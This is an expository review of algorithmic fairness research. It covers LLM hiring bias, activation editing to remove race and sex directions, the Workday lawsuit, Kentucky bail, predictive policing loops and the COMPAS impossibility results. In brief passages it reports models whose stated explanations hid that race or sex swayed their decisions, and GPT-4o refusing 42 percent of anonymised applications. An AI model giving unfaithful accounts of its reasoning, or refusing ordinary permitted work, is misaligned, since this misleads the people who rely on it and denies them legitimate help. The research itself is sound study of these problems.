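Wang and colleagues searched Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, which contain about 2.15 million examples, including 110,295 about safety. Of the safety examples, 5.8 percent mentioned gender, 5.1 percent race and 4.6 percent disability. Examples containing arguments for a group's equal standing were 34 percent rarer for disability than for gender and 40 percent rarer than for race. The researchers suggest that the models learned to favour the groups with the most examples of this kind, and that disabled people were disadvantaged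 because they had fewer.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from one family of models and only three groups, so disability would come last one time in three by chance, even if the examples had nothing to do with the outcome. Nobody retrained the model with more examples about disability to see whether the penalty went away.

The researchers also measured activations inside the larger Olmo model before and after tuning. They took pairs of candidates, changed one trait of the first candidate, and measured how far the change pushed the activations towards the answer "1" and away from "2". In the early layers, tuning made almost no difference. By the last layer, it had changed the effect of being a woman by +0.27, of being Black by +0.44 and of being disabled by −0.08. This pattern matches the models' choices, but a match at the last layer is almost guaranteed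 because the model computes its answer directly from those activations. The measurements help locate the change in the deeper layers but provide little evidence about why tuning caused it.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the data explanation more directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. They asked four versions of a smaller Olmo 3 model to write short stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's sex. A second model classified each main character as a man or a woman.

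| Version of the model | Odds of a female character, compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 2.31 times |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 times |
| After training on tasks with checkable answers | 3.14 times |

Carpenters and mechanics remained mostly men, so the stereotypes persisted even as the overall share of women rose. In the fine-tuning data, female words such as "she" were only 7.7 percent more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Neither count explains why the odds more than doubled.

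The untuned model cannot follow instructions, so it got a differently worded request, which may explain part of the first jump. Word counts are also a crude measure of what a model learns from examples. One answer that corrects a user for assuming an engineer is a man might matter more than a thousand uses of "he". But a developer who wanted to debias these data by counting words would have found them almost balanced, with slightly more words for men in the passages about jobs, and might have added more words for women.

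### Telling a model to ignore race and sex

An employer who rents a model from another company cannot retrain it and usually starts by instructing it not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, where a model read a résumé and decided whether to interview the person, the instructions nearly eliminated the effect of changing the name from one typical of white people to one typical of Black people.

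The researchers then made the request more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions stayed the same, but interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With Meta's description, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

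The gaps stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks deleted all praise of diversity, a seemingly obvious cause, from the text of Meta's careers page. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the request also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An employer who had tested one version of the request would therefore have learned little about how the models would respond to the next.

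The bias did not show in the models' explanations either. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed only the race or sex suggested by the applicant's name, but none of its written explanations mentioned race or sex.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found the same weakness in Japanese. They gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female first names, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on average. Telling the models to completely disregard the applicant's name and sex reduced the gap to 0.14, a change small enough to be chance. They tried only one wording of the instruction, so another may work better.

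Removing the names necessarily eliminated the gap in this experiment, because the male and female versions of each résumé were then identical. Real applications contain other clues to sex, as Isley and colleagues' admissions files did, and to race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over applicants whose résumés were the same except for a link to Georgetown or Emory.

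Removing names also caused a practical problem, because GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42 percent of the applications when a privacy filter replaced the name with a placeholder.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's activations while it processed a résumé. Their four-step method is related to the subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors.

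1. Run the model on invented texts about people whose race or sex is clear, and average the activations for each group, for example for people with white-sounding and with Black-sounding names.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, so that naturally large numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole to length 1. This gives a direction, u.
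3. Work out how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. Whenever the model reads a new text, move each activation v along u until it lies exactly at the midpoint.

The last step replaces v with

v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose the activations consist of two numbers that normally vary by the same amount, and their averages are (3, 1) for white-sounding names and (1, 1) for Black-sounding ones. The direction is then (1, 0), and the midpoint along it is 2.

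| The same résumé with | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A white-sounding name | (3.2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| A Black-sounding name | (0.9, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |

The second number, which might reflect programming experience, stays the same. The model makes this correction for race and for sex, at every word and in every layer. Setting activations to zero along the direction left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Moving them to the midpoint is less disruptive.

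In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually to below 1. It also worked for the college networks, although the researchers derived the directions from texts without such clues. Two models lost less than half a point of accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge, while the two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

Earlier work on word vectors suggests that some information about race may survive the edit. Karvonen and Marks measured whether the decisions still changed with the applicant's name, which is what an applicant would care about. They did not try to prove that the edit removed all information about race.

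Like most data repair, the edit requires someone to know in advance which traits to look for. The researchers derived directions only for race and sex, each with two groups, and not for age or disability, for which the other experiments found penalties. The edit also requires access to the model's internals. An employer can edit an open model on its own computers but has to ask the supplier of a commercial model to do it.

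### Many employers, one model

A prejudiced recruiter affects only one firm's applicants. In the audit studies, discrimination was concentrated in a minority of employers, so an applicant rejected by one of them could still be judged fairly elsewhere. If most employers use the same few models, the same applicants may be rejected everywhere.

Bone and colleagues estimated how often this could happen. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models picked the rival more than half the time. Ten models that decided by independent coin flips would exclude about 1 percent of applicants, and ten identical models would exclude about half. The untuned models excluded 5.6 percent and the tuned ones 17.3 percent.

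Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications, which employers want. If ten competent recruiters all choose a stronger applicant over a weaker one, they have not discriminated against the weaker one. But qualifications cannot explain the effect of age, because the researchers gave the same profiles different graduation dates. The tuned models excluded 20.1 percent of the older applicants and 14.5 percent of the younger ones.

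Whether tuning made exclusion more unequal depends on the measure. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9 to 8.3 percent before tuning and from 12.2 to 21.7 percent afterwards. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but the ratio between their rates fell from almost three to less than two.

The figures do not predict effects in the labour market, because each applicant faced a single rival and all ten models received the same request, whereas real employers write their own. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest that different requests could produce gaps of different sizes, though always in the same direction for race and sex. No single firm could detect the problem from its own records, which show only whom it rejected. Bone and colleagues therefore want regulators to compare the biases of different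 firms' systems, and developers to build their own post-training data instead of using the same public collections.

### The Workday lawsuit

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company whose recruitment tools many large employers use. The case is the legal test of shared screening software. Mobley claimed that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports the allegation that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him.

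On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The claims allowed include some under California law, which she held can apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, and one that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it.

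The ruling determines which allegations Workday must answer, not whether they are true. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. Whether the tools make the decisions matters less if recruiters simply follow the scores.

The experiments above did not test Workday's software, so they are not evidence for either side. The plaintiffs also allege discrimination against women and Black applicants, whom most of the tested language models favoured. Their claims about age and disability are closer to the findings on those models.

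## Judges and recruiters: what people do with the scores

Workday's defence, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, shifts attention to the people who receive the scores. If they follow the scores more often for one group than for another, they can create a disparity even when the model treats both groups alike. The most detailed evidence comes from bail decisions in Kentucky.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

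After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge, who decides within minutes whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. From March 2011, the officer added up points for 12 yes-or-no questions to get a risk score. McKay (2025) lists the questions in *Who decides?* A pending case added 7 points. Having no verified local address added 2, as did earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One earlier felony conviction would have raised the score to 14, the start of the high-risk range. The officer told the judge only the risk level, not the score.

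In June 2011 a new state law required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. About 90 percent of defendants were in those two groups, but before the law judges had spared only 32 percent from money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, measured the effect of the recommendation. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so any change in their treatment shows roughly how treatment of low- and moderate-risk defendants would have changed without one. Albright subtracted that change from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants, separately for each race.

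| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, March 2011 to June 2013 | 119,427 | 22,662 |
| Spared money bail before the law | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Effect of the recommendation, in percentage points | +17.5 | +9.4 |

The recommendation helped Black defendants about half as much. The difference of roughly 8 points could plausibly be as small as 1 or as large as 15, but the same pattern appeared among defendants with identical scores. Black defendants did have higher scores on average. If judges had followed every recommendation, this alone would have made Black defendants 3.3 points less likely than white ones to avoid money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so most of it arose after the scoring. (Whether the scores themselves were fair is a separate question, of the kind that the COMPAS dispute made famous.)

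Across the state, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants, largely because judges who saw many Black defendants followed it less often for everybody. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law overall, three-quarters of the racial difference disappeared, and the rest was small enough to be chance. The statewide difference therefore doesn't show that the typical judge treated Black and white defendants differently.

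For example, one judge might see 950 white and 50 Black defendants and spare 60 percent of each group from money bail, while another sees 500 of each and spares 30 percent of each. Together they spare 50 percent of the white defendants and 33 percent of the Black ones. Neither judge treats the two groups differently, so an auditor who checked each judge separately would not find this gap.

Albright's explanation is that recommendations protect judges from blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and a judge who releases someone without bail looks bad if that person commits a crime. A recommendation lets the judge shift the blame to the legislature. This protection may be weaker in racially mixed counties, where Albright suspects that lenient reforms attract more public scrutiny. However, those counties also tend to be less rural, and once Albright accounted for that, the link between a judge's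 response and the share of Black defendants was no longer statistically significant.

Albright (2025), a later version of the same paper, leaves the comparison by race out of its main text. It also gives a lower estimate of how much the recommendation increased lenient decisions for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, 30 to 40 percent instead of 50. The estimate is lower because the law gave judges new information in some cases, as well as a recommendation. Albright estimates that judges had already been consulting the risk level in about 80 percent of cases, so the information was new in the other 20 percent.

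Judges demanded money bail less often, but the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63 to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Presumably many of the defendants who no longer faced money bail could have paid it anyway. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform in 2018, found that these changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

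The Montreal AI Ethics Institute attributes the lack of any lasting rise in releases to judges who ignored the recommendations more often for Black defendants. This can explain only a small part of it, because Black defendants made up 16 percent of cases. If the recommendation had helped them as much as it helped white defendants, its average effect on bail would have been about 1.3 points larger.

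Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes Ho's study of judges who received an AI tool's recommendations to consider alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. The recommendations helped narrow the sentencing gap between men and women. But judges declined the alternatives more often for Black offenders, who were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white offenders and received jail terms averaging a month longer.

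### Experiments with advice

Court records show what judges did with a recommendation but rarely why. In an experiment, researchers can control both the advice and which people it concerns.

Psychologists have long known that people rely too heavily on machines, a tendency called automation bias. Selective adherence is the narrower idea that people follow a machine's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe about a group. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) summarises the study by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that proposed this idea. Participants in that study were more likely to rely on an algorithm's negative assessment if it concerned someone from an ethnic minority that people often stereotype, though they did not follow algorithms more than other sources in general.

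In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how risky defendants were. Seeing a risk score pushed the workers' estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Workers who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested whether people notice when a tool is biased. They asked 260 people to choose candidates for two jobs using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm, which participants could edit. Some participants received scores biased against an ethnic minority. When the researchers asked directly, about 60 percent of this group had not noticed the bias. People with more negative attitudes towards the minority were more likely to miss it, which is a problem for employers who rely on staff to catch the tool's mistakes. Yet participants changed more of the biased scores than of the unbiased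 ones, so some of them corrected the bias without recognizing it.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated language models that preferred applicants of a particular race. Even when the bias was moderate, people followed the models' recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

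Wilson and colleagues' participants mostly followed a biased tool, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's partly resisted one, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's followed advice selectively. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this variation. A person who can edit every applicant's score can notice when two similar applicants have very different scores, while a person who receives only a recommendation has less to compare. A high number of edits does not prove that the final scores were fair, however, because some of the edits may have been wrong.

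The participants also had little to lose by overriding a score, whereas a Kentucky judge who does so may have to defend the decision at the next election. The experiments are good evidence that people can overlook bias in a tool, but weaker evidence of how often professionals would follow such a tool.

### When people correct the model

Overrides can also reduce a disparity, as they did in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who take calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score and then decide whether to open an investigation. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated, while the workers' own decisions produced a gap of 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the algorithm could not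 take into account.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, because some of the children whom workers screened out may have needed help. Similarly, a judge who overrides a bail tool may be correcting its mistakes or may simply want to release fewer people. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare the judge with the tool at the same release rate and estimate how the people in jail would have behaved if released.

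Still, the Allegheny workers did much better than the doctors who used the health-care cost score. The doctors' choices barely raised the share of Black patients above what chance would have produced. Discretion helps only if the people who have it have information the model lacks and are less biased than the model. Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own, so they could not offer much protection against the model's.

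### Seven stages in Barcelona

Hiring usually involves several decisions by several people, and a disparity can enter at any of those decisions. *Applied and Filtered* follows the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. The agency's staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue.

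| Stage | What happens | What the agency cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements are discriminatory, since no procedure exists for reviewing them |
| 2 | The agency assigns the vacancy to one analyst | Whether analysts decide alike |
| 3 | The analyst chooses keywords and filters | Which keywords the analyst chose |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its profiles | How the platform ranks people, and whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
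| 5 | TalentClue returns a list | Whom it left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist by hand | Why the analyst chose or rejected anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | How the employer decided |

Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results look fair, but the figure for hires comes from the last stage, where the agency does not systematically collect results.

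Disparities had already appeared by the fifth stage. Women came up in searches for vacancies with a minimum salary €1,147 lower, on average, than the vacancies men came up for. The gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors, so women's tendency to work in lower-paid sectors did not fully explain it. It could have come from the employers' terms, the analysts' keywords, the platform's ranking or the candidates' profiles, and the agency's records don't show how much each contributed.

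More disparities appeared when analysts drew up the shortlists.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% |

Women did as well as men when competing for low-paid and part-time work, and worse for everything else. In real estate and architecture, they made up 27.0 percent of the candidates the search found but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, where they were already the majority, their share rose. Differences between age groups were larger in shortlisting than in final hiring, so later decisions seem to have offset some of the earlier ones.

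An audit of the software alone would test how TalentClue ranks people for a given search. It would not cover the analyst's choice of keywords, a decision to filter by age, or a shortlist the analyst wrote by hand. New York City's law on automated hiring tools has this limitation, because it requires a yearly audit of the tool but not of the process around it. An audit of the software also would not explain why the records contain nobody aged 55 or over. People that age may never have registered.

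However, the paper slightly overstates its case. It compares its findings mainly with an audit that looks only at total hiring rates, but an auditor could find the gaps in the table by splitting the totals by pay and hours. The paper also can't rule out the software as a source of the gaps, since neither the agency nor the auditors learned how TalentClue ranks candidates. The records don't include skills or experience, so the gaps don't prove that analysts passed over better-qualified women.

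Some of the paper's figures also need checking. It counts 242 records for candidates from outside the European Union and reports that 0.077 percent of them went forward to employers, which would be less than one person.

An audit's result also depends on when it is done. The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, without any documented attempt to reduce it. The overall share of candidates shortlisted also fell, from about 18 to 9 percent, but halving the chances of both men and women would have reduced the gap only to about 3 points. Something else must have changed, whether in the candidates, the vacancies or the analysts' habits.

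### Patrols and the records they produce

People's decisions also become data for the next model, as Lum and Isaac's simulation of drug policing in Oakland showed. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves mathematically why police can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, and officers record one crime for every two patrols in both. Because of past patrols, the records contain 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. Each month, the department could send all 100 of its patrols to the district with more recorded crime, or divide them in proportion to the records. In a third version, it sends them all to one district, but residents of each district also report 20 crimes a month.

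| Recorded crimes, A and B | All patrols to the top district | Patrols in proportion | All to the top district, with residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 and 40 (60% in A) | 60 and 40 (60%) | 60 and 40 (60%) |
| After one month | 110 and 40 (73%) | 90 and 60 (60%) | 130 and 60 (68%) |
| After two months | 160 and 40 (80%) | 120 and 80 (60%) | 200 and 80 (71%) |

In the first version, A's share of recorded crime climbs towards 100 percent because officers never go to B and so never find out that it has just as much crime. Residents' reports slow the climb, and A's share levels off at 78 percent, still far above the true 50 percent. Ensign and colleagues likewise find that reported crimes weaken the loop but cannot remove it.

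Dividing the patrols in proportion keeps the gap the same, but it never corrects the original error. If A really has slightly more crime, however, so that 100 patrols record 60 crimes there and 50 in B, even proportional patrols increasingly exaggerate the difference. A's share of recorded crime rises from 60 to 62 and then 63 percent over the first two months, and it keeps rising towards 100, although A has only 55 percent of the crime.

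Defenders of data repair have a good answer in this case. Ensign and colleagues show that a department can stop the loop by changing the data it feeds into the software, without altering the software. In the example, it could divide the number of crimes officers recorded in each district by the number of patrols sent there. With proportional patrols in the first month, 60 patrols in A record 30 crimes and 40 in B record 20, so both districts have one crime for every two patrols. The repair requires a record of where officers went as well as what they found, and at least some patrols in every district. It would also fail if officers stopped people more readily in one district, because each patrol there would then record more crimes for the same amount of wrongdoing.

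The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that hiring tools create the same kind of loop, in which each tool's choices enter the records that train its next version. This is a danger for models that learn to predict hiring, but not always for models that learn from job performance, as Rambachan and Roth showed.

Bail decisions can also feed back into risk scores. McKay notes that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty, and under Kentucky's 2011 formula a first misdemeanour conviction added two points. If a judge kept a defendant with a score of 4 in jail despite the recommendation, and the defendant then pleaded guilty to go home, that conviction would have raised the score to 6 at the next arrest, moving the defendant from low to moderate risk. A later check of the score against court records would have found no error, because the conviction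 was correctly recorded.

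## The COMPAS risk score: fairness criteria that conflict

Like Kentucky's judges, courts in Broward County, Florida, used a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. A company called Northpointe sold the score, COMPAS, which rates people from 1 to 10 and draws on a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they enter jail. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants. It published its investigation with *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which set out the case against the score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS predicted about equally well for Black and white defendants, and each side could support its claim from the same records.

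### Two readings of the same records

ProPublica counted defendants as flagged if they scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. It counted them as reoffending if the police booked them into jail for a new offence within two years, so anyone who committed a crime but was not caught counted as not having reoffended. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows.

| | Black | White |
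|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, but reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, and did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as lower risk. Its errors therefore tended to overstate the risk posed by Black defendants and understate the risk posed by white defendants.

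Northpointe looked only at the people COMPAS had flagged. Among them, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended, so a flag was about equally accurate for both groups. Other researchers added that the scores were calibrated. ProPublica replied that this was the view of Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal would see the matter very differently.

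COMPAS came close to predictive parity but failed to equalize error rates, while the hypothetical bank with 200 borrowers did the reverse. Raising the cutoff above 5, which some critics thought was too low, does not fix the unequal error rates. ProPublica found that when only scores of 8 or more counted as a flag, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

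*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious problem in the data, which contained too many reoffenders (45.1 percent of all defendants instead of 36.2 percent). The surplus inflates the share of flags that were correct but hardly affects the two error rates. If the surplus was proportionally the same in both groups, correcting for it lowers that share to about 54 percent for Black defendants and 50 percent for white defendants, and the dispute is otherwise unchanged.

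### How the rates constrain one another

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that Northpointe could not have met both sides' fairness criteria. Her argument uses four quantities, all calculated from the counts above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Base rate: share of the group who reoffended | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| PPV | Positive predictive value: share of flagged people who reoffended | 0.630 | 0.591 |
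| FNR | False negative rate: share of reoffenders not flagged | 0.280 | 0.477 |
| FPR | False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders flagged | 0.448 | 0.235 |

In a group of N people, pN reoffend. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying by this fraction gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

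FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For COMPAS, this comes to

Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448

White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends only on the base rate, so if the groups' base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too.

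Chouldechova calls the gap in COMPAS's error rates a direct consequence of this. She is right that some gap had to exist, but the formula doesn't determine its size. The false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, which is the product of three ratios. The difference in base rates alone would have produced a ratio of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones, which multiplied the ratio by 1.38, and its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplied it by 0.85.

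The formula also does not determine which criterion must be violated. If 61 percent of the people flagged in each group reoffended and the false positive rate was 26 percent in both, then at these base rates the score would miss 37 percent of white reoffenders and 62 percent of Black reoffenders.

Predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold despite different base rates in one narrow case, when everyone flagged reoffends. PPV is then 1, so the middle factor is zero and both groups have a false positive rate of zero. For example, a court would meet both criteria if it flagged only people certain to reoffend and missed half the reoffenders in each group. The flag would still not be calibrated, because unflagged people would reoffend more often in the group with the higher base rate.

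### The theorem for scores

Most risk tools give a number instead of a flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that estimate the probability of an event, and asked for three things:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People for whom the event does not happen have the same average score in both groups.
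3. People for whom it does happen have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions apply the idea of equal error rates to scores. Under the theorem, all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, because of the people scored at 0.3, three in ten reoffend, and so on for every score. Therefore

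(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The second and third conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning the score predicts perfectly. With COMPAS's base rates, a calibrated score that averaged 0.60 among reoffenders in both groups would have to average 0.42 among Black non-reoffenders and 0.26 among white ones.

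When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions but does not necessarily do so. A court could always meet them by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless, and a more informative one might fail. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to human judgement as well as to computers, and to a medical test for a disease that more women than men carry.

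### Statistical parity and equal error rates

Statistical parity conflicts with equal error rates for the reason that Matsui Smola and Smola gave in the case of cleaned features. If the error rates are equal, the groups' selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) × (share selected among positives − share selected among negatives),

where positives are the people for whom the predicted event is true. This is zero only if the base rates are equal or the system selects positives no more often than negatives, in which case it might as well draw lots.

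*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) gives the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young ones. A model that picks 30 percent of the applicants who would repay on time and 30 percent of those who wouldn't, in each group, meets both criteria but does no better than picking at random. A useful model that picked 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second in each group would meet equalized odds but not statistical parity, because it would preselect 40 percent of the experienced workers and 26 percent of the young ones.

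Bargh and colleagues want auditors and lawmakers to check base rates before relying on statistical parity. This is sensible but awkward, because measuring base rates requires trustworthy labels, and many auditors and lawmakers chose statistical parity to avoid needing them.

Statistical parity also conflicts with calibration. A calibrated score's average in each group equals that group's base rate, so when base rates differ, the groups cannot have the equal average scores that statistical parity requires.

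### What the theorems leave open

These results show that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a risk score cannot meet all the criteria exactly at the same time. They do not imply that every gain on one criterion is a loss on another, though people often read them that way.

Suppose two groups have the different base rates in the COMPAS data, but the score has a PPV of 61 percent and an FNR of 37 percent for both. Their false positive rates are then 43 and 26 percent. If a better score raises PPV to 80 percent for both groups and leaves FNR unchanged, the false positive rates fall to 17 and 10 percent. The gap more than halves, and PPV and FNR remain equal across the groups. It is unclear whether anyone can predict arrests that well.

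The theorems also concern exact equality, which auditors rarely demand. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version, but its bound is loose. If the three conditions are allowed to fail by 1 percent, the bound guarantees a conflict for imperfect scores once base rates differ by about 10.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 12 points in the COMPAS data. If they are allowed to fail by 5 percent, it guarantees a conflict only once base rates differ by about 32 points.

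In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed PPV, FPR and FNR each to differ by up to 5 points between groups. They found many combinations that satisfy all three limits when base rates differ by 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20. The base-rate gap in COMPAS falls in that range. In the last column below, the figures for white defendants are unchanged and the gaps in all three measures are just under 5 points.

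| | White | Black, actual | Black, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were right | 59.1% | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.8% | 28.3% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 28.0% | 52.5% |
| Share of group flagged | 34.8% | 58.8% | 38.2% |

With the adjustment, the court would wrongly flag about 300 fewer Black defendants but miss about 470 more who went on to reoffend. Even a tolerance of 5 points amounts to 90 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend.

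In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of grouping people. In 29 of them, they could find a list of people to select that met all three criteria within the tolerance, for at least some list lengths. A smaller difference in base rates did not always make this easier. They succeeded for long commutes in New York, where base rates by race differed by 21 points, but failed for results in Ukraine's German exam, where town and country differed by 18. This is because the identity contains the odds p/(1 − p), which differed by a factor of about four in the exam (27 against 9 percent) but only 2.4 for the commutes (69 against 49 percent).

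However, they made these lists knowing the true outcomes, and deliberately included 30 percent wrong choices. This proves that a fair list exists, but not that a model could produce one from what is known in advance. They leave that problem open.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to require something weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, define a criterion that keeps some of calibration's desirable properties and is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. A judge who wants a score of 0.3 to mean a 30 percent risk for everyone would still need full calibration.

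### An accounting identity

In January 2026 the trade-off acquired an exact size. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume only that a score is calibrated for the population as a whole, and prove that for yes-or-no events

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives).

Miscalibration is the difference in how often people in the two groups reoffend at the same score. Imbalance is the difference in average score between people in the two groups with the same outcome. Both are averages, weighted most heavily where there are many members of both groups. The mean squared error measures inaccuracy. The right-hand side is zero if this error is zero or if the group makes up the same share of reoffenders as of non-reoffenders, which are the two exceptions in the 2016 theorem.

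The identity can be checked on COMPAS by treating the flag as a score with two values. Black defendants made up 66 percent of those who reoffended and 55 percent of those who did not, and the mean squared error was 0.226, which gives a total of about 0.026. Imbalance accounts for 56 percent of this total and miscalibration for 44 percent. The miscalibration share is higher than one would expect from Northpointe's defence. Most of it comes from people COMPAS did not flag. In that group, 35 percent of Black defendants and 29 percent of white defendants reoffended.

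Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side a "total unfairness budget". A change that doesn't affect accuracy can therefore only move unfairness from one criterion to another, while better accuracy shrinks the total. When they trained models on the COMPAS data with more and more features, the total fell along with the error. Standard fairness methods tended to reduce one violation but increase another and raise the total.

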